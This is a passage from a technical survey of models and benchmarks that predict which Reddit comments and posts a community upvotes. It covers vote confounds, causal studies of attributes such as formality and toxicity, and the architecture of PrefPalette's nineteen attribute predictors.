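VASTU's comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and newer models have superseded GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. CommunityBench, by Lin and Wei, has newer material, with 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities between December 2020 and September 2025. Each item contains a post, about four replies and a community profile that GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments. A random guess picks the community's favourite reply about 25% of the time.

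The best of the 17 language models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o and 37.3% for the newer Grok-4. Models did better on large subreddits than on small ones. They also did better with raw conversations from the community than with a summary, which again suggests that examples of a community's behaviour are more useful than a description of it.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored only 31.5%. That seems to agree with VASTU's results on reasoning, but Lin and Wei limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut R1 off before it finished. The published results for both benchmarks include no models newer than 2025, so they don't show how well the strongest current models predict community votes.

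The age of the comments also matters for trained models. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a predictor of joke upvotes trained on all years scored 0.783 on jokes posted after 2018, while one trained only on data up to 2018 scored 0.741. VASTU does not test for this kind of decline, because its training and test comments come from the same nine months. A model trained on VASTU's comments would probably do worse on today's Reddit.

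Old comments can also make prediction too easy. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* points out that popular items have more copies on the web, so a language model may have seen them more often in its original training. The model could then predict popularity from how often it has seen a text instead of from the text's qualities.

### What votes measure besides approval

No direct model could reach 100% accuracy, even if it captured a community's taste perfectly, because votes also depend on factors outside the text, of which timing is the best documented. The later-but-higher rule keeps pairs in which timing put the winner at a disadvantage. DialogRPT's one-hour limit makes the two replies' chances more equal, though an hour can still matter in a busy thread.

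Visibility depends on votes as well as timing. Reddit uses votes to decide which comments to display prominently, so a comment that gets ahead early also gains more readers. Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, may add to this effect because it writes answers from existing comments and quotes some of them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports that the comments Reddit Answers selected had a median score percentile of 0.91 within their threads, against 0.45 for the others. The selected comments had also appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. If readers follow the quotations back to the thread and vote, comments that were already popular will gain further.

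Earlier votes can also directly influence later ones. The creators of the Stanford dataset cite a 2013 study by Lev Muchnik and colleagues, which found that a high visible score makes further upvotes more likely. They caution that the totals may therefore differ from what independent voting would produce. The later-but-higher rule does not remove this effect, because a late comment that receives a few quick upvotes can also benefit from it.

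The result also depends on who is there to vote. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Only people who happened to read a thread could vote on it. They may differ from the subreddit's membership as a whole, and the public vote totals do not identify them.

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained one scorer on conversations alone and another on conversations plus Reddit metadata, such as the subreddit and time of posting. The metadata made vote predictions more accurate, but language models trained with the scorer that used it did worse on the intended tasks, which included recognising humour and sentiment. A scorer can therefore become more accurate by learning circumstances that have little to do with a reply's quality.

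Even when people upvote a comment because they approve of it, they may not be judging its helpfulness, which SHP's creators meant their labels to reflect. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on SHP and had another language model compare their answers to chatbot prompts with reference answers. All three did worse than the versions not trained on SHP. Restricting the subject matter and filtering by score did not solve the problem. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that visibility, humour and conformity to local norms also attract votes, and that forum comments differ in style from an assistant's answers. Humour and local norms are part of the community judgments to be predicted, but visibility still distorts votes as a measure of those judgments.

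The highest accuracy a model could reach from the text is unknown, because nobody can rerun a Reddit thread with the same members and a different order of comments. A preference accuracy of 65% might be far below that limit or fairly close to it. In the psychological studies, by contrast, Hoffman could correct for a judge's inconsistency because the judge had rated the same cases twice.

### Why the accuracies are not comparable

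Each research group deals with these distortions in its own way, and its choices determine how hard the test is.

| Dataset or model | What counts as preferred or approved | Best result for a direct or prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | More net votes than a reply posted within an hour of it | 68.3% of pairs |
| SHP | Posted later, with a higher score | 72–73% of pairs |
| ComPO | Posted later, with at least twice the votes | 66.2% of pairs (science) |
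| KARMA | At least 40% of the parent comment's score | 70.8% of comments; AUC 0.75 |
| VASTU | Above the subreddit's 95th percentile, against LOW comments | AUC 0.71 (Gemma) |
| CommunityBench | Most popular of about four replies | 40.3% of items |

Suppose a scorer is right on 80% of pairs with a wide gap in votes and 55% of near-ties. Its overall accuracy is 75% if wide gaps make up 80% of the test pairs, but 60% if they make up 20%. SHP therefore recommends reporting accuracy separately for different ratios between the two vote scores.

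In VASTU, Goyal and colleagues found that ModernBERT's AUC rose from 0.70 when HIGH meant the top 10% of comments to 0.74 for the top 5% and 0.79 for the top 1%. The models they compared ranked in the same order at every cutoff, so comparisons within one dataset are much safer than comparisons between datasets.

ComPO's accuracies are about six to nine percentage points lower than SHP's, even though its rule requires a wider gap, which should make its pairs easier to predict. Several differences could be responsible. ComPO's subreddits include many political forums, where approval may be harder to predict than in forums for practical questions. ComPO also excludes pairs with very unequal lengths, which removes a possible clue, and the two projects used different language models.

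Under KARMA's rule, a reply's label depends partly on the popularity of the parent comment. A reply with 8 points counts as rewarding under a comment with 15 points, because it has more than 40% of that score, but not under a comment with 25. *LLUMI* (2026), which trains a writing assistant for mental-health support, instead pairs comments from the top 2% of scores with comments from the bottom 15%. It also requires a difference of at least 15 points, which excludes nearly all pairs with similar scores.

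A model's score on one test may carry over poorly to another. DialogRPT was 68.3% accurate on its own pairs, but its AUC on VASTU was only 0.59. The two tests differed in their communities, years and definition of approval, and VASTU compares comments from different threads, which DialogRPT was not trained to do. The scores of PrefPalette and of the vote predictor in ValueScope, a system for studying community norms, may also carry over poorly. Measuring how much PrefPalette's attributes add requires comparing it with a direct model trained and tested on the same pairs.

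## Studies of which attributes raise or lower a community's approval

A preference model can predict votes accurately without showing which properties of a comment affected them. Comparing the average scores of formal and casual comments doesn't isolate the effect of formality either, because the two kinds usually also differ in length, subject and author. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in tests of reward models. If the negative texts in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will appear to penalize negativity.

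What researchers want to know is how approval would change if one attribute changed and everything else stayed the same:

effect = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)].

Here x is the post, y₁ and y₀ are two versions of a reply that differ only in the attribute, and R is the approval each version receives. Reddit's data contain only the version somebody wrote. Some researchers therefore have a language model write the other version and a vote predictor score it. Others use real votes and adjust statistically for differences between posts.

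### Approval as a curve

*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses rewriting and builds on the return potential model, a theory of social norms that Jackson published in 1966. The model represents a norm as a curve, with the amount of a behaviour on the horizontal axis and the group's approval or disapproval on the vertical axis. Members of a forum might dislike one-word answers, approve of answers a few paragraphs long, and dislike anything longer. The highest point of the curve, called the point of maximum return, is the amount of the behaviour that earns the most approval.

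Earlier researchers applied the model with qualitative methods. Park and colleagues estimate the curves from text, using comments posted from 2019 to 2023 in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. The curves cover six attributes: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity.

Each comment first needs a score for each attribute. GPT-4 reads pairs of comments and labels which one is, for example, more formal. A smaller model learns to imitate these labels and then compares each comment with at least 30 others. The comment's score is the share of comparisons it wins, so a formality of 0.2 means that it is more formal than about 20% of the comments it is compared with. The smaller models agreed with human judgments on 67% of pairs for sarcasm in finance and 93% for humour in science, with the other combinations in between. Verbosity needs no model because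 it depends only on the number of characters.

Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, then rewrites 50,000 comments per subreddit at five levels of each attribute, with instructions to preserve their meaning. For supportiveness, the levels run from "very toxic" to "very supportive".

Four filters keep 67% of the rewrites:

- A preprocessing filter drops unsuitable source comments, such as edited comments and bare links.
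- A lexical filter drops refusals, unchanged copies and rewrites with stray phrases like "My answer:".
- A fluency filter uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It drops rewrites more than one standard deviation from the average for the original comments. The average is 2,747 and the standard deviation 6,860, so only rewrites above about 9,600 fail, which is a loose limit.
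- A content filter drops rewrites that score below 0.5 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

Finally, a vote predictor estimates how each version would score. Park and colleagues fine-tuned DialogRPT, the model trained on Reddit as a whole, on each subreddit's votes. Given each comment's text, post title and posting time, the predictor picked the higher-voted of two random comments 73.9% of the time on average.

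In an example from Park and colleagues, the comment "ty!" is rewritten more formally as "thank you". Formality rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and predicted approval from 2 to 5, so they attribute a gain of 3 in approval to a gain of 0.2 in formality. Both versions thank the other person, under the same post and at the same time, so the content, post and timing can't explain the difference. They repeat the comparison for thousands of comments and average the changes in approval for similar changes in formality to get the subreddit's curve.

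### What the curves show in thirteen communities

All 13 subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, though to different degrees. In the three politics subreddits, predicted approval hardly changed between neutral and formal comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. Despite their political differences, r/democrats and r/republican had similarly shaped approval curves for several attributes, while r/libertarian more strongly preferred formal, detailed and supportive comments.

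r/askscience had a stronger preference for supportive comments than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, which was more tolerant of rude, casual and toxic ones. The results for humour are harder to interpret because Park and colleagues give two conflicting accounts. In their main text, they place r/askscience's point of maximum return at the serious end, which fits its rule against jokes. In their appendix, they report that r/askscience had a significantly stronger preference for humorous comments than the other two science subreddits, and suggest that a joke within the rules is usually a high-quality comment.

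Moderation could produce such a preference without any general taste for jokes. The predictor's training data exclude deleted comments, so the jokes they include from a strictly moderated forum are mainly ones that moderators allowed. The predictor may then give a machine-written joke a score similar to theirs, even if moderators would have deleted it.

Comments in the two forums differ much more clearly. Park and colleagues compared comments by users who took part in both. On 0-to-1 scales, these users' comments in r/shittyaskscience scored 0.33 higher on humour, 0.29 higher on sarcasm and 0.28 lower on politeness than their comments in r/askscience. People therefore adapt to a forum, but this comparison doesn't show whether voters reward them for it.

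Park and colleagues also followed the curves over time. In 2021, members who disliked the culture of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. Predicted approval in the new forum moved towards that of r/stocks and r/pennystocks, with more reward for supportiveness and less for humour, while r/wallstreetbets moved the other way. Park and colleagues suggest that the original forum may have changed because some members left. They had no comparable forum that did not split, so other events that year could explain the change equally well. People who used both forums wrote in nearly the same way in each, with differences of less than 0.02 on all five attributes compared.

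Jackson's theory predicts that a norm is more likely to change if people feel strongly about it but disagree. To test this, Park and colleagues used the average and spread of approval at each level of an attribute in 2019–2020 to predict the change in approval by 2021–2023. The relationships were statistically significant but weak. Average approval alone explained between 4% (for supportiveness) and 27% (for humour) of the variation in later change (R²). Adding the spread raised the highest figure to 28%.

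Even this relationship may be partly an artefact, because Park and colleagues define change as the earlier approval minus the later approval. If true approval stays at 1.0 but is estimated first at 1.3 and later at 1.0, it will appear to start high and fall by 0.3. Random error alone can therefore make strong norms look more changeable.

### The limits of rewriting

Each curve shows how the predictor's output changes. No subreddit members voted on the rewrites, so a curve describes the community only to the extent that the predictor has learned what its members approve of.

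The headline accuracy of 73.9% overstates how good that knowledge is. The predictor was 61.7% accurate with the comment alone and 66.1% accurate with the post's title added. The rest of the gain came from the time of posting, which is the same for a comment and its rewrite and so is little help in predicting which of them members would prefer. Both lower figures also come from pairs of different human comments, and nobody knows how accurately the predictor ranks two versions of the same comment when a machine wrote one of them.

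Goyal and colleagues warn that features which predict approval may reflect surface regularities rather than a community's norms. If the best-liked comments in a forum come from experts who happen to write formally, a predictor can learn to score formal comments higher, even though voters care only about expertise. Rewriting an ignorant comment formally would then raise its predicted score. Rewriting separates the attributes during testing, but does not correct a predictor that has already learned to confuse them.

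The rewrites are also imperfect. Annotators familiar with the subreddits judged 86% of them at least roughly equivalent in meaning to the originals, and thought 71% could appear in the subreddit, compared with 91% of the originals. In politics, they took only 13% of the rewrites for human writing, often because the text was too "politically correct". In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers similarly judged 81.8% of polished academic claims consistent with the originals, though they often disagreed with one another (κ = 0.25).

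A rewrite that preserves a text's meaning can still change attributes other than the one it targets. Changing "ty!" to "Thank you" makes it more formal, but also triples its length and removes the exclamation mark, so verbosity and enthusiasm change too. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) notes that a tool that makes text more formal may also alter its punctuation, emotional intensity and conversational style. None of ValueScope's four filters checks whether the other five attributes stayed the same.

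Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice as a partial remedy. Suppose the language model turns "thank you" back into a casual comment, which the predictor scores 3. The original "ty!" scored 2, so the difference of 1 between the two casual versions must come from incidental changes, such as tidier spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 5 − 3 = 2 for formality, instead of 3.

The proof that this works on average assumes that the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. Fixing typos in every rewrite satisfies the first assumption. Removing exclamation marks from formal rewrites and adding them to casual ones violates it, so the double rewrite still mixes the effect of punctuation with that of formality. The method also measures only what the scorer responds to, so it would improve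 ValueScope's rewrites but would not add any real votes. PrefPalette doesn't need votes on rewrites because it uses the rewrites as training data for recognising attributes.

### Adjusting real votes for other influences

The simplest way to study real votes is to have people read the comments. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. For each post, coders with experience in substance-use research compared the highest- and lowest-scored relevant comments from a similar time and wrote down why the community might have preferred one over the other. This method can reveal norms missing from existing lists of attributes, but it cannot separate their effects, because two comments by different people differ in many ways at once.

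*The Language of Approval* handles that problem statistically, on a much larger scale. It analyzes 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020, using more than 100 text attributes, including readability, toxicity, politeness, the share of sentences that are questions, and the frequency of various types of word. It covers the posts that open discussions, whereas ValueScope covers comments.

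A post counts as highly upvoted if its score is in the top quarter for its subreddit and month. For each such post, the researchers drew three comparison posts from the bottom half in the same subreddit on the same day. This produced about 813,000 posts.

The next step, risk stratification, groups posts that had similar chances of success, leaving aside their wording. In each subreddit, a model predicts success from the author's record: how often the author posts, how often moderators remove those posts, what scores they usually get and how old the account is. The researchers sort posts into ten bands by this prediction and discard bands in which the successful and unsuccessful posts still have very different authors. A well-known member's post is then compared mainly with posts by similar members.

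A logistic regression estimates the effect of wording within these bands:

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₁A₁ + … + βₙAₙ + author's record + fixed effects.

Here p is the probability that the post is highly upvoted, and the A terms are its text attributes. The fixed effects give a separate baseline to every subreddit and band, and to each calendar day and hour of the day. The estimated effects of wording therefore do not include differences that arise because high scores are common in a subreddit or because few people are awake at a certain hour.

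The exponential of β is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of success change when an attribute rises by one standard deviation. The table gives the four effects the researchers examined most closely. The third column applies each ratio to a post with a 25% chance of success, and the last shows how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to eliminate the effect.

| Attribute | Odds ratio | A 25% chance becomes | R² needed to eliminate the effect |
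|---|---|---|---|
| Framing as a broad discussion, not a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32% | 0.16 |
| Readability | 1.40 | 32% | 0.15 |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19% | 0.13 |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24% | 0.02 |

Most other effects were small. Words that express positive emotion had an odds ratio of 1.04, comparisons 1.03, tentative words such as "maybe" 0.97, and conjunctions 0.92. Authors with accounts less than 90 days old had 6% lower odds of success than others, but they gained more from readability, with an odds ratio of 1.65. When the researchers split the data into two periods and repeated the analysis, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.76.

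The effects also depend on the type of approval. In 2020, users could pay to give a post an award or "gold". Adverbs slightly raised the odds of a high score (1.05) but lowered the odds of an award (0.98), while words expressing sadness raised the odds of gold (1.06). Paying for an award takes more commitment than voting, so people who pay may value different things from the average voter.

### What makes an adjusted effect causal

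*The Language of Approval* describes its effects as causal only under the assumption of selection on observables, which means that among posts with the same measured background, nothing unmeasured influences both the wording and the votes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot test this assumption, and that an experiment on users' posts would be unethical or unrealistic.

The study's sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden background factor would have to be to eliminate each attribute's effect. For framing, readability and questions, it would have to be stronger than the strongest measured factor, the author's usual score, which has an R² of 0.12. A much weaker factor could eliminate the effect of toxicity.

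Images could plausibly confound these results, because the analysis uses only text even though its 100 subreddits include r/selfie and several meme forums. A person posting an impressive photograph may write a short, readable title with no question in it, while a person asking for help may write several questions and attach no image. If voters are responding to the photograph, its effect will appear in the regression as an effect of the wording.

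A further difficulty is that the framing effect, an odds ratio of 1.43, is better evidence about which kinds of post succeed than about what an author would gain by rephrasing a given post. Framing here is a mathematical dimension of the posts' meaning, which the researchers named by reading the 30 posts that scored highest on it and the 30 that scored lowest, with GPT-5 as a check. The dimension separates people who want to start a conversation from people who need help, and rewording a post would not turn one into the other.

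### Written rules and hidden criteria

The researchers also checked whether subreddits tell people what earns approval. They read the rules of the five forums, including r/worldnews and r/DnD, where a model trained on the forum's own posts predicted success best. The rules mainly covered formatting, civility and what people may post. Several asked for clear titles, but almost none advised people to use numbers or comparisons, explain causes or look ahead, all of which raised the odds of a high score.

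*The Language of Approval* calls this a "policy-practice gap". Five forums are too few to show how common the gap is, and some of the missing advice would hardly be worth giving. The odds ratio for numbers, for example, is only 1.02. Rules also have a different purpose from votes, since they mark what moderators will remove and votes rank what remains.

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated moderation criteria in comment removals. They trained a separate model on removed and surviving comments from each of 97 subreddits. During training, the model splits each comment into two parts and scores both, so it learns to score short phrases as well as whole comments. They then scored the same vocabulary with different subreddits' models to produce a table of how strongly each phrase signals removal in each community.

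The word "mod", short for moderator, scored from 0.18 to 0.99 depending on the subreddit. To find out whether the models were detecting complaints about moderators or just the word, Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that used it without criticism. Sixteen of the 60 models they tested marked all 50 for removal.

In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the real comments containing "mod". Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that some forums tolerate no discussion of moderators. However, their data exaggerate the removal rate because they contain equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, while moderators normally remove about 5%. At that normal rate, 90% in the balanced data corresponds to about 32% in the forum. Kim and colleagues also warn that the models may have learned spurious patterns instead of what moderators intended.

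Written rules also predicted removals poorly. ChatGPT predicted removals with an AUC of 0.72 when it knew only the subreddit's name and 0.63 when it received the official rules, compared with 0.90 for a model trained on past removals. The drop may not come from the rules alone, because the first prompt asked whether moderators would delete the comment and the second asked whether the rules prohibited it. Supplying the rules did help in r/fantasyfootball, where the rules are unusual.

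### Where the designs agree and clash

All three designs indicate that communities dislike hostility. It lowers predicted approval in ValueScope and real scores in *The Language of Approval*, and insults to a person's intelligence were among the strongest signals of removal in Kim and colleagues' data. The effect on real scores is small and fragile, perhaps partly because moderators remove much of the worst material before many people can vote on it. Very casual language also seldom helps in either the rewriting or the adjusted results, although it lowers the adjusted odds by only 2%.

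ValueScope's curves show higher approval for polite comments in several subreddits, but *The Language of Approval* found no significant effect of politeness. One possible reason is that the regression in *The Language of Approval* holds toxicity and emotional words constant, whereas ValueScope's polite rewrites usually change them too. Another is that politeness may matter more in a reply to one person than in a post addressed to everyone.

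A third possible reason is that *The Language of Approval* estimates a single effect per attribute for all 100 subreddits. Its fixed effects account for some subreddits having higher scores than others, but not for differences in what they reward. If some subreddits like politeness and others dislike it, the effects could cancel out, as they do in pooled training.

Its own prediction tests suggest that such differences exist. Models trained on one subreddit's text attributes had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for one model trained on all subreddits. On individual subreddits, the local model's advantage ranged from +0.23 to −0.17. Local models did best in forums with distinctive language, such as r/nosleep and r/DnD, and worst in meme and image forums. In VASTU, by contrast, separate training hardly helped ModernBERT, which reads the full text. Attribute scores probably reveal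 less than the full text about which community a post comes from, so a pooled model that uses them is less able to adjust its weights to each community.

ValueScope has a separate curve for each community, but nobody voted on its rewrites. *The Language of Approval* uses real votes, and estimating its adjusted effects separately for each subreddit would help show how those votes differ between communities, at least in forums with enough posts. The paper also suggests a field experiment that avoids altering anyone's posts, in which a forum gives writing advice to randomly chosen users and compares how their posts are received.

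## How PrefPalette predicts votes through nineteen attributes

ValueScope uses separate models to measure attributes and to predict votes, and the researchers compare the results afterwards. PrefPalette, developed by several of the same people, connects the two kinds of model, so the vote predictor receives information about a reply's attributes while it scores the reply.

PrefPalette uses machine-written rewrites to train nineteen small models, called attribute predictors, each to recognise one attribute. A preference model then combines the predictors' output with its own representation of the post and reply.

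### The nineteen attributes

Nine of the attributes concern style and manner, and the other ten are the Schwartz values.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Style | Formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness |
| Manner towards other people | Supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour, empathy |
| Schwartz values | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism |

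Li and colleagues chose the style attributes because they affect how well a text communicates, and the attributes of manner because they affect whether a group finds the text socially acceptable. They added the ten values to represent deeper motives that surface features don't capture.

Six of the nine come from ValueScope. Park and colleagues found them by having GPT-4 sort the top 5,000 subreddits into 30 topics and identify the prominent norms in each, then consulting people who knew the subreddits. PrefPalette adds directness, assertiveness and empathy. Li and colleagues also give toxicity as an example of an attribute, although it isn't on their list. ValueScope treats toxicity as the low end of supportiveness, and PrefPalette seems to do the same, since its example of a very unsupportive comment is openly hostile.

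Some evidence suggests that the ten values cover most of what people care about. Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries added survey questions about local values they thought the list might be missing, and that the answers fitted the existing ten. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, writes that people are seldom conscious of their values when making everyday decisions, which is a reason to infer values from behaviour such as voting. PrefPalette measures only how strongly a single comment expresses each value.

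Li and colleagues do not regard the list as complete. For example, it leaves out technical and factual correctness, which probably matters a lot in a forum like r/AskHistorians. The method would work the same way with other attributes.

### Rewriting comments at five levels

To train the predictors, Li and colleagues needed texts that differ in one attribute but are otherwise the same. Such texts are rare among natural comments, and some combinations of attributes, such as very formal and very funny, hardly occur.

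They therefore took 100 comments from each of 680 active subreddits and had Llama 3 405B, a large open language model, rewrite each one at five levels of an attribute. For a rewrite of comment y at level l of attribute a, they want three conditions to hold:

- content(rewrite) ≈ content(y)
- A_a(rewrite) ≈ l
- A_k(rewrite) ≈ A_k(y) for every other attribute k.

Here A_a(y) is the amount of attribute a in y. The procedure gives 680 × 100 × 5 = 340,000 texts for each attribute. Five versions of a comment form ten pairs, so there are 680 × 100 × 10 = 680,000 training pairs per attribute, or about 12.9 million for all nineteen. In every pair, the version Llama wrote for the higher level counts as having more of the attribute, so the pairs need no human labels.

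Li and colleagues give one full example, a comment about a joke post that describes a real medical symptom. The five versions of the comment differ in supportiveness.

| Level | What the rewrite does | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scolds people for laughing at a serious problem | 57 |
| 2 | Complains more mildly that nobody discusses the symptom | 36 |
| 3 | States flatly that the problem is common and seldom discussed | 18 |
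| 4 | Agrees and is glad that someone raised it | 24 |
| 5 | Thanks the poster warmly and says the symptom can be hard to live with | 49 |

Supportiveness rises as intended, but other attributes change too. The extreme versions are much longer than the neutral one, which is the most formal. Length alone would not help a predictor much here, since always choosing the shorter text as more supportive is right for only six of the ten pairs. Empathy is a more serious problem because it rises with supportiveness, so a predictor trained on such examples could learn to detect empathy instead and still get nearly every pair right.

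Li and colleagues write that their method ensures that paired texts differ only in the target attribute, but their own example contradicts this. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a 2025 paper on training reward models with rewritten answers, calls perfect rewrites of this kind intractable and treats a language model's rewrites as approximations. Its definition of a perfect rewrite also allows a change in one attribute to affect others. For example, making a reply more empathetic would normally make it more supportive too.

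Some of PrefPalette's attributes are too closely related to satisfy its third condition. Tradition and conformity, for example, both involve yielding to social expectations. According to Schwartz, conformity means deferring to people one deals with regularly, such as parents or bosses, while tradition means deferring to religious and cultural customs. It would be hard to make a short comment much more traditional without also making it more conformist.

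Both texts in a training pair are rewrites, as in the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues propose, so the predictor cannot use changes that Llama makes at every level to tell them apart. This removes a common source of error, because a predictor trained on rewrites paired with original comments could learn to recognise machine-written text instead of the attribute. The predictor can still learn from changes that depend on the level, such as the extra empathy in the more supportive versions.

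### Learning attributes from pairs

Each attribute predictor is a version of Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, about 400 times smaller than the model that wrote the examples. It reads a text and returns a score, r_a. Its training uses the same loss as a preference model, but the winner is the text with more of the attribute instead of the one with more votes:

loss = −log σ(r_a(higher level) − r_a(lower level)).

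Li and colleagues apply the function σ to the score to convert it to an intensity between 0 and 1. A score of 3 becomes 0.95, and a score of 1 becomes 0.73. The order of the texts does not change.

The alternative, training the predictor to reproduce a number assigned to each text, is difficult because people use numerical scales inconsistently. According to *You are an expert annotator* (2024), even a single annotator may start to read part of a scale differently after seeing more examples.

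Annotators can compare items instead of rating them on a scale. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested one way of doing this, best–worst scaling, on judgments of how positive or negative words and phrases are. An annotator sees a few items, usually four, and picks the most positive and the most negative. With four items, these two choices determine the order within five of the six possible pairs. For the same total number of annotations, best–worst scaling was significantly more reliable than rating scales, and its advantage was greatest with about five or fewer annotations per item.

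That evidence concerns human annotators, whereas PrefPalette's labels come from instructions to Llama. Training on pairs still helps, because Llama's levels may mean different things for different comments. For example, a level-4 rewrite of a joke may be less formal than a level-4 rewrite of a legal explanation. Training on the level numbers would treat the two as equally formal, while training on pairs assumes only that a comment's level-4 rewrite is more formal than its level-3 rewrite.

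The drawback is that the pairs don't record how far apart two levels are, so a pair from levels 1 and 5 is recorded the same way as a pair from levels 1 and 2. The predictor also never compares versions of different comments during training, so its ranking of two unrelated comments depends on how well it generalises.

The predictors were almost always right on rewrites that Li and colleagues had kept out of training. For comments, their accuracy ranged from 98.4% for sarcasm to 99.8% for directness. These tests treat the attribute level in Llama's instructions as the correct answer, so they measure whether a predictor can recover that level. ValueScope's attribute models did less well on a harder test, which compared them with human judgments of comments. Human readers might also disagree with PrefPalette's predictors more often, especially about sarcasm. In Li and colleagues' equations,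 a predictor's only input is the reply, and it can be impossible to tell whether "great idea" is sarcastic without the post it answers.

### Combining the attributes by attention

The second stage uses real votes. Li and colleagues collected posts and comments from 2022 and formed pairs in which one comment had more votes than the other, even by just one. They report up to 100,000 pairs per subreddit in their main text, but 10,000 per subreddit, or 6.8 million in total, in an appendix. They follow ValueScope's rules for choosing comments, which exclude any less than a day old when the data were collected because their votes might still have been changing.

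For each reply, the preference model reads the post and reply together and converts them into a hidden state, h, a list of 3,200 numbers. A direct model would compute the preference score from h alone. PrefPalette also runs the nineteen attribute predictors and takes a hidden state from each, h₁ to h₁₉. Each predictor would compute its attribute score from its hidden state, which contains much more information than the score.

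Li and colleagues argue that hidden states suit the theory better than scores, because people are influenced by attributes without explicitly calculating them. This argument is loose, since a list of 3,200 numbers is no closer to human thought than a single number. The practical case is stronger, because a formality score of 0.8 gives only the amount of formality, while a hidden state might also reflect whether the formality comes from technical vocabulary or elaborate courtesy. Other systems, including a simpler version of PrefPalette, use explicit scores.

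The model next decides how much weight to give each attribute. It first computes an attention score, e_i, for attribute i:

e_i = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_i + W₂h + b₁) + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of numbers that transform the attribute's hidden state and the text's hidden state so that the model can add them together. The function tanh squeezes each number in the sum into the range from −1 to 1, and the learned list v reduces the result to a single number. A formula called softmax then turns the nineteen attention scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

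α_i = exp(e_i) / [exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₁₉)].

This type of attention comes from machine translation. Earlier translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead let the system search the original sentence for the parts relevant to the next word. *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model* (2016) writes out the same tanh and softmax steps for translation. PrefPalette applies attention to attributes instead of the words of a sentence, and the post and reply determine which attributes are relevant.

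The tanh lets the weights depend on the post. Without it, the term W₂h would add the same amount to every attribute's attention score, which would leave the softmax weights unchanged. Because tanh flattens large values, a change in h can move one attribute's score a lot and hardly affect another's. The bias b₂ has no effect on the weights because it is added equally to every score.

The model then averages the attributes' hidden states according to their weights, adds the result to the text's hidden state and computes the reply's score, P:

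h_attr = α₁h₁ + … + α₁₉h₁₉

h_combined = h + γh_attr

P(x, y) = wᵀh_combined + b.

The number γ sets the overall influence of the attributes. It starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it along with the other parameters, using the same loss as for a direct model.

Substituting the second equation into the third separates the score into two parts:

P(x, y) = [wᵀh + b] + γ[α₁s₁ + … + α₁₉s₁₉], where s_i = wᵀh_i.

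The part in the first brackets comes from the text and has the same form as a direct model's score. The rest is a weighted sum over the attributes, much like an attribute-only model's. Since the attention weights are always positive, s_i determines whether an attribute raises or lowers the score.

These equations don't take the community's name as input, so a model can learn a community's preferences only by training on that community's votes or by recognising the community from its posts.

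### A worked example with three attributes

Suppose a model uses only three attributes, formality, humour and sarcasm, to score the joke about the Goths as a reply to a serious question about Rome. Its attention scores are 2 for formality, 1 for humour and 0 for sarcasm. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

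Now suppose somebody posts the same joke under a meme about Rome. The attribute predictors return the same hidden states because the reply is the same, but the new post changes h, which changes the attention scores. If humour's score rises from 1 to 3 and the other two scores stay the same, the exponentials are 7.39, 20.09 and 1.

| Attribute | Score under the question | Weight | Score under the meme | Weight |
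|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 2 | 0.67 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.26 |
| Humour | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Sarcasm | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |

Formality's weight falls by more than half even though its attention score stays the same. The weights must add up to 1, so each one depends on all the attention scores.

Suppose s is −1 for formality (the joke is casual), 2 for humour and 0 for sarcasm. With γ at 0.5, the attributes contribute 0.5 × (−0.67 + 0.48), or about −0.09, to the prediction under the question, and 0.5 × (−0.26 + 1.42), or about 0.58, under the meme.

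Suppose also that a rival reply's attributes add nothing to its score, and that the text part of the score puts the joke 0.3 below the rival in both threads. The joke is then 0.39 behind under the question, with a 40% chance of winning, and 0.28 ahead under the meme, with a 57% chance. In practice the text part would change with the post too, so a direct model could also learn to favour the joke under the meme.

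### Removing the attributes during training

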